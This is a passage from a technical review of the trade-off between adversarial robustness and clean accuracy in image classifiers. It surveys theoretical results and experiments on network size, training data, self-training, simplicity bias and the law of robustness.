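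Ilyas and colleagues also removed non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they took an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the training image. Standard training on these new images produced a network with good clean and robust accuracy. When they built the images with a standard network instead, training on them gave good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

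These experiments are the best evidence that photographs contain useful patterns that an attacker can reverse. They don't show how much accuracy a network must lose without those patterns, because robust features may be enough to reach the same answers. Ilyas and colleagues describe one such task, in which standard training finds an accurate but fragile rule and adversarial training finds a perfectly accurate and robust one.

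Non-robust features may not explain every adversarial example either. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that exploit these features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in a particular network's weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are useful at all.

### Whether real classes are far enough apart

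The theorem works because an attacked example of one class can look like a clean example of the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued that this does not happen in standard image collections such as SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

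| Collection | Usual budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training images | Smallest distance, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, broad classes | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Without a handful of duplicates and very noisy images (three of SVHN's 73,257 training images, for example), all the distances exceed twice the budget.

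If the classes are at least 2r apart, assigning each image to the nearest class is both accurate and robust. After an attacker moves an image by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the rule still labels it correctly. If the CIFAR-10 distances held for all possible images, this rule would withstand an attack budget of 27/255, more than three times the usual one. Tsipras and colleagues' task has no such gap, because normal distributions extend without limit and the two classes overlap.

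The weak point is that the rule needs the distance to every image that could belong to a class, but a collection contains only some of them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that very close images of different classes must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

This argument is weak, as samples from Tsipras and colleagues' task show. Two examples from opposite classes differ randomly in 10,000 weak features, and at least one of those differences is almost certain to be large. In a collection of 50,000 such examples, every pair from opposite classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, compared with a budget of 0.06. The collection would easily pass the separation test, although the theorem rules out a rule that is both highly accurate and robust. In many dimensions, large distances between sampled images are therefore weak evidence about whether a trade-off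 exists. The measurements also leave out the full ImageNet, where many classes are similar breeds or objects.

Human vision is a better argument that a rule can be both accurate and robust. People still recognise images altered within the usual budgets, so a person is an example of such a rule. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use non-robust features that people ignore. A network as robust as a person might then be only as accurate as a person. They add that even where a perfect rule exists, a network that depends on non-robust features will lose accuracy when it is trained not to use them.

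Yang and colleagues also found signs that much of the accuracy loss comes from poor generalisation, meaning that what a network learns from its training images does not carry over to new ones. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of unaltered training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images. The standard network scored 100% and 93.8%. Under attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was about 93% on training images but 43.5% on test images.

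They tried to narrow these gaps with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On SVHN, adding dropout to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy under the PGD attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy by only 0.9 points, to 86.4%, still far below the standard network's accuracy.

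### Too few training images

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* that clean accuracy falls because of poor generalisation, as adversarial training needs more examples than standard training to find a good rule. If they are right, the loss will disappear with unlimited data, whereas if the theorem's task resembles photographs, it will remain.

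Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the idea with an example in which the inputs are mostly whole numbers and the correct output equals the input. An attacker can move an input slightly up or down without changing the correct output. The correct function is therefore flat around each whole number, like a staircase, and it is both accurate and robust.

With 40 examples, standard training draws a straight line through the points, which is right at every whole number, including those missing from the sample. Adversarial training has to produce a flat step around each point in the sample, which makes the curve more complicated, and it does badly at the missing numbers. With 25,000 examples, no numbers are missing, and adversarial training finds nearly the correct staircase. If the correct function is a flat line instead, adversarial training helps at every sample size.

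Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, worked out the same effect for linear regression, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. When several sets of weights fit the data equally well, their method chooses the set with the smallest ℓ2 length. If there are three inputs with true weights (4, 0, 0) and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), the example determines only the third weight. The method sets the other two to zero and arrives at (0, 0, 0).

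Now add the example (1, 1, 0), with its correct output of 4. The first two weights must sum to 4, and the shortest solution is (2, 2, 0). The new information is accurate, and the first weight is now closer to the truth, but the second has moved away from it. Whether this matters depends on how much each input varies. For independent inputs with mean zero, the average squared error is

error = λ₁ · (error in weight 1)² + λ₂ · (error in weight 2)² + λ₃ · (error in weight 3)²,

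where each λ is the variance of an input. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, the error rises from 1 · 4² = 16 to 1 · 2² + 10 · 2² = 44.

The general theorem splits the change into a benefit and a possible cost. Let v be the part of the weight error that the extra examples remove, w the part that remains, and Σ the matrix of variances and covariances of the inputs. Then

old error − new error = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv.

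The first term is never negative, but the second can be. In the example v is (2, 2, 0) and w is (2, −2, 0), so the terms are 44 and −72 and the error grows by 28. The extra examples don't increase the error if all inputs vary equally and independently, or if the data determine every weight.

Results on CIFAR-10 fit this account. In the 2019 study, an adversarially trained network classified every training image correctly, with and without an attack, but only 87.3% of unaltered test images, compared with 95.2% for a standard network. The network had enough capacity to fit the training images robustly, though this doesn't show that it could represent a rule that also works on new ones. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, the difference between standard and adversarially trained networks in accuracy on unaltered images shrank as the subsets grew.

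Results on handwritten digits are less clear. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy only when there were few training images, the opposite of what the finite-sample account predicts. Raghunathan and colleagues also saw a benefit with few images but no loss with many, and they attribute the disagreement to a better starting point for training. They expect the loss on CIFAR-10 to vanish with more data, but this extrapolates beyond the 50,000 images available. Even with 20 million synthetic images, the most robust WideResNet-28-10 remained less accurate than its standard counterpart.

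### Self-training as a remedy

If a shortage of examples causes the loss, unlabelled images might help, because they are easy to collect. Robust self-training uses them in three steps:

1. Train a standard network on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets.

The standard network is accurate on ordinary images, so training the new network on its labels keeps the two networks' predictions close, while training against the attack makes the new network robust. In the regression example, unlabelled inputs would show that the second input varies most and that a mistake in its weight adds a lot of error. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in linear regression without noise, self-training never increases the ordinary error, and that the error under attack falls to the same level.

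They also tested self-training on CIFAR-10, using unlabelled photographs from Tiny Images. It improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every training-set size, with the largest gains at the smallest size. The extra photographs seem to be essential, because when Yang and colleagues ran a version without them, clean accuracy was between 83.9% and 85.1%, hardly better than the 83.5% from adversarial training.

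The proof assumes a linear rule, perfectly accurate labels and a bias toward small weights. Deep networks also have many solutions that fit the training data, but nobody knows exactly which one training selects. Self-training changes both the number of images and the source of their labels, so its success on photographs is not a clean test of the regression theory.

### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy too

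Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, proved that when data is scarce, adversarial training can even leave a classifier less robust than standard training does. In their task, the first number in each example is y · r/2, which always reveals the class. All the other numbers are noise, and there are more of them than training examples. The attacker may change only the first number, by less than r/2, so the correct class never changes.

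With so few examples, a linear classifier can separate the training set by its noise alone, because random points in a small set differ by chance. Adversarial training reduces the useful signal from r/2 to r/2 − ε and leaves the noise unchanged. The classifier that separates the altered examples by the widest margin then puts less weight on the signal relative to the noise, in proportion to r − 2ε. With r = 12, raising the training budget ε from 0 to 4.5 reduces r − 2ε from 12 to 3.

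The classifier becomes less sensitive to attacks on the signal, but it makes more errors on unaltered examples because it depends more on noise. Clarysse and colleagues proved that the second effect outweighs the first, so robust error rises with every increase in the training budget.

The same reversal occurs in photographs when the attacker can black out a 2-by-2 patch of a CIFAR-10 image. Adversarial training gave lower robust accuracy than standard training on small subsets of the training images, but higher robust accuracy on large subsets. These attacks remove information about the object. The theorem covers attacks on the signal alone and attacks with a small limit on the sum of all changes, but not the ℓ∞ budgets that most image experiments use.

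### Pixel changes against rotations

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues concerns accuracy on unaltered examples. Tramèr and Boneh extended the theorem's task and showed that robustness to pixel changes can also conflict with robustness to other attacks, including small rotations.

An easier case introduces the method. Suppose a second attacker has an ℓ1 budget of 2, which limits the sum of all changes. This attacker can turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, or shift each of the 10,000 weak features by a mere 0.0002. Combine the two attackers as follows:

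- The ℓ∞ attacker takes an example of class +1 and reverses its weak features.
- The ℓ1 attacker takes an example of class −1 and reverses its strong feature.

Both attacks produce inputs with the strong feature of class +1 and the weak features of class −1. These inputs look the same but belong to opposite classes, so a rule that classifies one correctly must misclassify the other. The accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to at most 100%, and no rule does better on average than a coin toss.

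For rotations, Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid, like pixels, and let the strong feature vary a little around y. The weak features are interchangeable, so moving them around changes nothing that matters. All that a small rotation or shift achieves is to move the strong feature to one of N positions. A shift of up to three pixels in each direction gives N = 7 × 7 = 49. The proof has four steps:

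1. Start with an example of class +1 and move its strong feature to a random one of the N positions. One unusual value among N random ones is hard to detect, so the result looks almost like a grid of weak features only. The remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.
2. Do the same with an example whose weak features belong to class +1 but whose strong feature belongs to class −1. It also ends up looking almost like a grid of weak features only.
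3. Since the two results look nearly alike, reversing the second move on the first result produces something close to an example with a strong feature of class −1 and weak features of class +1. The two moves together still place the strong feature in one of the N positions, so they count as one permitted rotation or shift.
4. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η can produce the same combination from an example of class −1, by reversing its weak features. Nearly identical examples now need opposite answers.

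The average error under the two attacks is therefore at least 1/2 minus a term proportional to 1/√N. Tramèr and Boneh calculated this bound for N = 49, at least 200 weak features and η = 2/√d. A rule that uses only the strong feature has at most 8% error under the pixel attack, and a rule that ignores the 49 positions has at most 5% error under the rotation attack. But any single rule has an average error of at least about 42.5% across both attacks.

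Networks trained on real images show a much milder conflict. On CIFAR-10, training against pixel changes of 4/255 alone gave 71.0% accuracy under that attack, and training against rotations and shifts alone gave about 83% under those. A network trained against both got 65.7% when the attacker could choose the worse of the two for each image, compared with the 71.0% it could have reached without any conflict. On handwritten digits, the network trained against both got 83.8% and could have reached 91.4%.

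The proof requires the attacked examples to look alike, and Tramèr and Boneh point out one reason why photographs don't always meet this condition. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges. A system could send images with black edges to the rotation-trained network and all others to the pixel-trained one, which would give the best possible average accuracy under the two separate attacks.

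Such a system would be vulnerable to an attacker who combines a smaller rotation with smaller pixel changes. Tramèr and Boneh tried this kind of combination on their jointly trained networks, and accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on the digits.

The model also represents a rotation as moving one important pixel among interchangeable ones. But in a photograph, neighbouring pixels are related, and the evidence for an object is spread over many of them. Tramèr and Boneh warn that such simple distributions do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. The proof also does not explain the accuracy lost on photographs turned by 90 or 180 degrees, because it concerns small rotations that an attacker chooses.

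Later work suggests that the conflict depends on the kind of movement. In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, Sun, Li and Lin (2021) trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256 against pixel attacks with increasing numbers of steps. As robustness to pixel changes grew, robustness to rotations and shifts tended to fall, while robustness to small local distortions rose steadily on all three datasets.

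Sun and colleagues then developed a training method that balances clean accuracy against all three kinds of robustness. It searches for networks in which none of the four can improve without another getting worse. They report a better balance than earlier methods achieved, but users still have to decide how much clean accuracy or rotation robustness to give up for protection against pixel changes.

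## Proofs that a simple decision rule can force the trade-off

If photographs resemble the task of Tsipras and colleagues, no network can be both highly accurate and robust, however large it is. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) assumes instead that a robust rule exists, since people seem to classify photographs robustly. Nakkiran constructed two tasks in which simple classifiers can be accurate but not robust, while a more complicated classifier is both.

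### Adding up many weak clues

The first task has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is a list of numbers, and each number independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. The attacker may change every number by up to ε = 1/2. The simple rules are linear rules, which multiply each number by a weight, add the products and output the sign of the sum.

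A linear rule that gives k of the numbers equal weight and ignores the rest is right on clean inputs when more than half of those k numbers match the label. An attacker can move each number by 1/2 towards the wrong class, which shifts their sum by k/2. The rule is then still right only if more than three quarters of the k numbers matched before the attack.

| Decision rule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
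|---|---|---|
| One number | 51% | 51% |
| Sum of 3 numbers | 51.5% | 13.3% |
| Sum of 101 numbers | about 58% | below 0.001% |
| Sum of 10,000 numbers | about 97.7% | almost 0% |
| Sum of 10,000 numbers, each rounded first | about 97.7% | about 97.7% |

On average, each number contributes 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 in the direction of the label. (Nakkiran's paper gives 0.01, a slip that doesn't affect the argument.) The sum of 10,000 numbers therefore averages 200 in that direction, with a standard deviation of 100, but the attacker can shift it by 5,000.

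Rounding each number to the nearer of −1 and +1 undoes the attack, because a 1 that the attacker has lowered to 0.5 becomes 1 again. A linear rule cannot do this rounding. Even without rounding, though, random changes of the same size raise the sum's standard deviation only from 100 to 104, and accuracy stays at about 97.3%.

Nakkiran also proved a trade-off for linear rules that add up a subset of the numbers:

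robust accuracy ≤ (clean error)^γ,

where γ is a positive constant that depends on the budget. A rule that uses k numbers is wrong whenever all of them mismatch the label, so its clean error is at least 0.49^k. Its robust accuracy is at most about e^(−0.115k) for ε = 1/2, because a three-quarters majority becomes exponentially unlikely as k grows. Together these give γ ≈ 0.16. The bound is loose, since it would still allow the sum of 10,000 numbers a robust accuracy of 54%. But it does show that within this family, robust accuracy must approach zero as clean accuracy approaches 100%.

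### A robust rule that is exponentially harder to compute

In the first task, the robust rule needs only one extra step. Nakkiran's second task shows that the difference in complexity can be enormous. Each input contains a random string z of n zeros and ones, plus one extra number:

x = (ε · g(z), z), with label y = g(z).

Here g is a function with values 0 and 1 that no reasonably fast procedure can predict better than guessing. Without an attack, a simple rule that reads only the extra number is always right. An attacker with budget ε can change that number from 0 to ε or back, which makes it useless. If the budget is small, rounding still recovers the string z, so a robust rule exists, but it has to compute g(z) from the string. If g is a random function, that essentially means looking up the answer in a table with 2ⁿ entries, which is more than 10³⁰ for n = 100.

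Photographs have no single pixel that reveals the label, so Nakkiran's full version hides the extra number. It uses n pairs of numbers between 0 and 1. The first number in each pair is random, and the second is larger by 2ε · g(z), wrapping round at 1. Each number looks uniformly random by itself, so only the gaps reveal the label. Random noise is very unlikely to hide all the gaps, but an attacker can close each one by moving both numbers by ε. A second set of pairs encodes the string with gaps of 0.5, which an attacker with a budget below 1/8 cannot erase.

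Nakkiran concedes that such a hard function is unlikely to occur in nature and suggests a milder version, in which g is hard only for networks of the size in use. If human vision is evidence that a robust rule exists, it is also evidence against the extreme version of the second task. In the tests by Geirhos and colleagues, people recognised many photographs after seeing them for 200 milliseconds, so their rule can't require an exponentially long computation.

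Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, proved a similar result for neural networks on data that a flat boundary can separate. Their construction has three steps:

1. Place points on a regular grid in all but one of the d coordinates, and set the last coordinate to 1/2.
2. Raise each point very slightly if it belongs to one class, and lower it very slightly if it belongs to the other.
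3. Let the attacker move each point by less than half the distance between neighbouring grid points.

A flat boundary at height 1/2 classifies every point correctly, but the attacker can push any point across it. A robust boundary has to pass well below every raised point and well above every lowered one. With ten grid values per coordinate and d = 10, there are a billion points, and their classes can form any pattern. Li and colleagues proved that for some patterns, the number of weights a network needs to achieve low robust error grows exponentially with d.

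This exposes a gap in Yang and colleagues' argument that robustness and accuracy are compatible because image classes are far apart. Distance guarantees that a robust rule exists, but not that a network of practical size can compute it. However, the exponential bound is a worst case. For the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, it could require more weights than any computer can store, yet people recognise these images robustly. Li and colleagues also found that if the data lie on a surface with only k dimensions, the required network size grows exponentially with k instead of d.

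Fitting the training examples robustly takes far fewer weights, about n · d for n examples. A network can therefore be robust on all its training images and still be too small to represent a rule that is robust on new ones. This could explain why adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks do much better on training images than on test images, although a shortage of training images would have the same effect.

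### What would tell the two accounts apart

In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, even the best possible rule must give up accuracy to be robust, whereas Nakkiran's tasks force this trade-off only on simple rules. A single network that matched the best standard accuracy on new photographs while remaining robust to perturbations of the usual size would therefore show that robustness on those photographs does not require losing accuracy.

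Without such a network, the most useful evidence is how the accuracy loss changes as capacity grows. If simple rules cause the loss, a sufficiently large network should be able to avoid it, whereas if the data cause it, it should level off above zero. Levelling off would still be ambiguous, because training may fail to find the right rule or may have too few examples. Experiments with larger networks therefore need to hold the data and the training method fixed.

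Yang and colleagues built proof-of-concept networks that are both accurate and robust on some of their image collections. This suggests that networks can represent accurate and robust rules for those images, but it does not show how to train such networks with existing methods.

Another approach is to estimate the limits that the data impose on every classifier. Some proofs that vulnerability is unavoidable rely on concentration, the tendency of high-dimensional data to lie close to any sizeable set of inputs, including the set that a classifier gets wrong. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated this effect from samples of real datasets and concluded that it is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. More robust classifiers may therefore be possible, though perhaps with lower clean accuracy.

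### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Nakkiran's proofs concern artificial tasks. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves a more general relation between a network's size and its robustness. It measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of a change in the network's output to the change in the input that caused it. If L is small, small changes to an image change the output only slightly.

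For n training examples with d numbers each and a network with p parameters, their law of robustness is

L ≥ roughly √(nd/p),

leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely the network fits the data. Fitting n examples at all takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a small L takes about nd.

The law rests on three assumptions. The labels contain some randomness, and the network fits them more closely than this noise should allow, so it has partly memorised the noise. The parameters have a limited size. And the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that the output f(x) of any smooth function stays close to its average:

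probability that |f(x) − average| ≥ t is at most 2 · exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant of the data. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy this condition.

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are random values of +1 and −1:

1. To fit the labels, f must equal +1 on about half the examples and −1 on the others.
2. By isoperimetry, a function with a small L rarely takes both values. At least one of them has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
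3. The chance that one fixed function fits all n examples is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²).
4. With N functions to choose from, the chance that any of them fits is at most N · exp(−nd/L²).
5. A network with p parameters can compute about e^p meaningfully different functions, so a fit is very unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L².

For CIFAR-10, n = 50,000 and d = 3,072. If we ignore the constants, L would be at least 55 for a network with 50,000 parameters, 3.2 for one with 15 million, and 1 for one with 154 million.

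Real images probably have far fewer effective dimensions than pixel values, which would lower these requirements. Using a reduced dimension, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a good robust ImageNet network would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while robust networks at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. They call this estimate highly speculative, partly because the law concerns ℓ2 distance and the fit to training data, while experiments usually measure ℓ∞ robustness on test images. A transformer with about 10⁹ parameters has since reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, so substantial robustness is possible below their estimate.

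The law also does not determine accuracy on new images. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd parameters are enough by placing a smooth bump of the right height at each training example. This function fits the training data and has a small L, but it is zero almost everywhere else, so it would be useless for classifying new images. The requirement also does not apply if training stops before the network memorises noise.

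*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) weakens several of the law's assumptions, for example by allowing outputs with several numbers and training examples that depend on one another. It also cites an analysis in which networks that train only their last layer, on top of fixed random features, remain non-robust at every size, so size alone may not be enough for robustness. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on parameter size for two-layer networks. With three layers, the law can fail without that limit.

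Classifiers need a different measure, because multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes L ten times larger without changing any label. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, used the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They proved that a classifier that fits the training labels more closely than the noise should allow has

average distance ≤ roughly √(p/(nd)),

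when p is at least n and some further conditions hold. With p = n, the limit is 1/√d, or about 0.02 for CIFAR-10 if the data are scaled to a typical size of 1. Keeping the average distance constant as d grows again takes about nd parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the average distance grew as networks became wider.

### Training that settles for the simplest features

A network that can represent a robust rule may still fail to learn it. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using artificial data in which they knew every useful feature and its complexity. Each feature is a single number. In a linear feature, one class has positive values and the other negative ones, so one threshold separates them. In a 5-slab feature, the classes alternate across five bands of values, so separating them takes four thresholds.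 A 7-slab feature takes six.

They first used standard training on data with one linear feature and many slab features, any one of which was enough for perfect accuracy. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples. Shuffling the linear feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the slab features left it unchanged, even when there were 249 of them. Networks trained without the linear feature learned the slab features and were still perfectly accurate, so a lack of capacity does not explain why the other networks ignored them.

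This preference can also reduce clean accuracy. When Shah and colleagues added noise that limited the linear feature to 95% accuracy, the networks still relied on it and scored about 95%, although any of the 7-slab features would have given 100%.

They also proved the preference for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with a linear feature, a 3-slab feature and many pure-noise coordinates. After training, the weights on the linear feature are at least about √d times as large as those on the slab feature. The test error is close to zero, so one can't tell from clean accuracy that the network has ignored a useful feature.

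One might expect adversarial training to help, because a rule that uses more features is harder to attack. Shah and colleagues tested this on data with ten 5-slab features and ten 7-slab features. The 7-slab features were more complicated but also more robust, because they had wider gaps between the classes. A rule that used only the 5-slab features could withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 0.30, while one that used all twenty features could withstand up to 0.62.

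| Hidden-layer width | Budgets with 100% clean and robust accuracy | Budgets at which training failed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | up to 0.1 | 0.2 and above |
| 1,000 | up to 0.25 | 0.3 and above |

When training succeeded, the networks relied entirely on the 5-slab features, and shuffling the 7-slab features had no effect. When it failed, clean accuracy and robust accuracy were both about 50%, no better than guessing. Networks of both widths could represent the rule that uses all twenty features, and increasing the width to 2,000 did not help. Shah and colleagues attribute the failure to problems in the optimisation.

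In this experiment, clean accuracy fell even though the data allowed a perfectly accurate and robust rule and the network was large enough to represent it. But it fell suddenly, from 100% to 50%, whereas on photographs it declines gradually as the budget grows. The networks were also small and fully connected rather than convolutional. The experiment shows that adversarial training can miss a robust rule, but not how often this happens with photographs.

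The features a network relies on may depend on where its training starts. In another experiment with standard training, Shah and colleagues started with a network that had already learned slab features and then added a linear feature. The network came to use the linear feature but still relied partly on the slab features. They did not test whether starting this way would also help adversarial training.

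### How far the ideal boundary moves

Nakkiran's results apply to restricted sets of rules. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) asked how much accuracy a classifier must lose to become robust when any rule is allowed. They compared two ideal rules for a two-class task. The Bayes classifier assigns each input to the more likely class, which gives the highest possible clean accuracy. The adversarial classifier has the highest possible robust accuracy at budget ε.

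They bounded the Hausdorff distance between the regions that the two rules assign to the same class. This is the farthest that any point of one region lies from the other region, measured within a bounded part of the input space:

- distance ≤ C · √ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners
- distance ≤ C · ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth

C is a constant that depends on the data, the norm and the number of dimensions. The result requires probability densities that are continuous and don't change too abruptly near the boundary. One class must also become clearly more likely as an input moves away from the boundary, which excludes wide regions where the classes are almost equally likely.

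The boundary moves because every input within ε of it is open to attack. Each unit of boundary length therefore lowers robust accuracy by roughly ε, so shortening the boundary raises it. Suppose the Bayes boundary has a sharp corner in two dimensions and the adversarial classifier cuts it off at a distance r. The boundary becomes shorter by about r, which adds about εr to robust accuracy. But the area on the wrong side is about r², and the class densities there differ by about r, which subtracts about r³. The two effects balance when r is about √ε. A smooth boundary has no corners to cut, so it moves less. A circle of radius 1, for example, shrinks by an amount proportional to ε.

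The theorem limits how far the boundary moves, and this in turn limits how much clean accuracy is lost. The classes are equally likely on the Bayes boundary and almost equally likely nearby, so moving the boundary by a small distance w reduces accuracy by an amount at most proportional to w². The loss is then at most proportional to ε when the boundary has corners and to ε² when it is smooth. In the smooth case, doubling a small budget would quadruple this limit. In real networks, doubling the budget only about doubles the measured loss, but these networks are not ideal classifiers and the usual budgets may be too large for the comparison.

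For photographs, the bounds may be too weak to be useful. With a smooth boundary, C grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions and the usual budget is 8/255, which gives a product of about 96, while pixel values only range from 0 to 1. The version of the theorem for finite training sets requires at least about (1/ε)^(1.5d) examples, which for CIFAR-10 is a number with thousands of digits.

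The result also doesn't contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues. Their task has a strong feature with only two possible values, so it lacks the continuous densities that Morris and colleagues require. The task's perturbation budget is also large enough to reverse all the weak features, whereas the new bounds are most informative for very small budgets.

Even at a fixed budget, the loss of clean accuracy may depend on which robust rule training produces. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives examples in which several rules achieve the highest possible robust accuracy but differ in clean accuracy. In such cases, a training method that selected the rule with the highest clean accuracy would reduce the loss without reducing robust accuracy.

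## Experiments that change network size, training data or the training method

The proofs don't settle whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable for photographs or comes from the size of networks, the size of training sets or the training method. Experiments can help separate these explanations. If networks are too small, larger ones should lose less accuracy when trained on the same images. If training sets are too small, more images should help a network of the same size. If the training method is the cause, another method should recover accuracy with the same network and images.

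### Wider and deeper networks

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size by making the layers of a CIFAR-10 ResNet ten times wider. They trained the narrow and wide versions with standard training and with adversarial training against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. Adversarial training lowered the narrow network's clean accuracy from 92.7% to 79.4%, a loss of 13.3 points, and the wide network's from 95.2% to 87.3%, a loss of 7.9 points. On handwritten digits, the smallest networks gave every image the same label after adversarial training, although they classified digits accurately after standard training.

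Widening the network raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 much less, from 43.7% to 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. The wide network already fitted its training images under attack, so its remaining errors came from poor generalisation.

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, tested depth instead, on ImageNet. They started with ResNet-152, a 152-layer network that was already among the deepest in common use. Their training attack took 30 steps, compared with seven for Mądry and colleagues. More layers barely improved accuracy with standard training, but with adversarial training, robust accuracy kept improving substantially up to 638 layers. Xie and Yuille concluded that adversarial images are a more complicated distribution to fit than clean ones, and that networks considered deep are still shallow for this task.

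Their experiments mainly measured robust accuracy, so they don't show whether depth also reduced the loss of clean accuracy. The robust scores are also hard to compare with those on RobustBench. The attack budget was 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet, but the attack succeeded only if the network predicted one particular wrong class, picked at random from the 1,000, which is much harder than causing any error. ResNet-152 scored 39.2%. Adding unaltered images to each training batch, an obvious way to protect clean accuracy, cut the score to 20.9% unless the network had separate normalisation layers for the two kinds of image.

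### One training recipe at three sizes

Salman and colleagues trained all their ImageNet ResNets with the same recipe, which makes these networks a cleaner test. The table compares their accuracy losses on clean images with the losses on altered images from Gavrikov and colleagues, in percentage points, for an ℓ∞ training budget of 4/255.

| | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-50-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
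| Weights | 10 million | 26 million | 69 million |
| Loss on clean images | 17.3 | 11.9 | 8.6 |
| Loss at low contrast | 48.3 | 54.4 | 49.3 |
| Loss on the rotation set | 13.1 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

The clean loss, meaning the accuracy on ordinary images lost by training adversarially, halves from the smallest network to the largest. The extra size adds 7.2 points of clean accuracy under standard training and 15.9 under adversarial training, as expected if limited capacity restricts robust networks more. The contrast loss shows no such trend. The pattern is the same for networks trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. From smallest to largest, their clean losses are 16.7, 13.0 and 10.1 points, and their contrast losses are 44.4, 51.5 and 46.8.

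This suggests that the two losses have at least partly different causes, and that limited capacity contributes to the clean loss but does little to explain the contrast loss. The conclusion is slightly weaker when accuracy is measured as a share of the standard networks' accuracy. At low contrast, the adversarially trained networks keep 33%, 35% and 40% of it, with the largest network keeping slightly more than the others.

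Three related architectures can't establish how network size affects the accuracy lost to adversarial training. ResNet-50 differs from ResNet-18 in block design as well as depth, while WideResNet-50-2 differs from ResNet-50 only in width, so the series varies more than one property. Each figure comes from one training run, and the shared training settings may suit one size better than another.

The series also can't show whether some of the clean loss would be permanent. A curve that levels off at about 4 points fits the three clean losses almost exactly, but a curve that keeps falling towards zero misses the middle one by less than half a point.

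Results from transformers are a further reason not to extrapolate, because increasing size alone barely helped. Among adversarially trained XCiT networks, going from 26 million to 104 million weights raised clean accuracy only from 72.3% to 73.8%, and accuracy on low-contrast images and the rotation set hardly changed. The two larger networks have no standard versions for comparison, so it is unknown how much accuracy they lost to adversarial training.

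### Changing how simple the decision rule is

A larger network may still learn a simple rule, so Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, changed the rule's simplicity while keeping the network's size the same. They started with CLIP models, which learn from photographs paired with captions, and fine-tuned them (trained them further on a new task) using unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

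In the ResNets, they changed the activation function, which each layer applies to its sums. The usual function, ReLU, sets negative values to zero, so its graph has a sharp corner. They rounded off this corner with a parameter β, where β = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU and smaller values give a smoother function. To check the effect, they gradually blended the low or the high frequencies of two images and measured how much the network's scores changed. They used the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency sensitivity to measure simplicity.

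| ResNet-50 | β = 1.0 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.8 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity ratio | 1.59 | 2.01 | 2.24 | 2.39 |
| Clean accuracy | 96.0% | 96.2% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Under PGD | 41.2% | 40.7% | 28.1% | 26.6% |
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected photographs) | 90.2% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
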